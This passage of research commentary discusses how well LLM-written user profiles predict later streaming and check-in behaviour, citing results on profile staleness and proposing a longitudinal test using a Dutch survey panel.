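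Streaming data make it possible to test a profile against what the person actually watched. Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, wrote text profiles of 10,000 users from the first 80% of their viewing histories and tested them on the last 10%. The top ten recommendations based on these profiles contained 31% fewer of the items people went on to watch than those based on a simple numerical average of their past viewing. Adding a separate summary of recent viewing narrowed the gap to 22%.

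For the 1,761 users who rewatched nothing during the test period, the text profiles did better than the average. The advantage was statistically clearer in lists of 100 recommendations than in lists of ten. This might mean that a general description stays accurate longer than a record of particular choices. However, the researchers identified these users from their later viewing, so a system couldn't know in advance whose profile would still fit.

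*SCaLRec* (2026) compares old and fresh versions directly, but uses numerical representations of users instead of text. In one test on data from Foursquare, an app where people record the places they visit, it replaced only the current representation with an older one and kept the list of possible recommendations fixed. Accuracy fell steadily as the representation got older. A similar test of written profiles would not need new participants, because the Dutch survey has repeatedly questioned the same people. Researchers could write three profiles of each person, using answers up to 2018, 2020 and 2022, and test all three on the answers from 2023.
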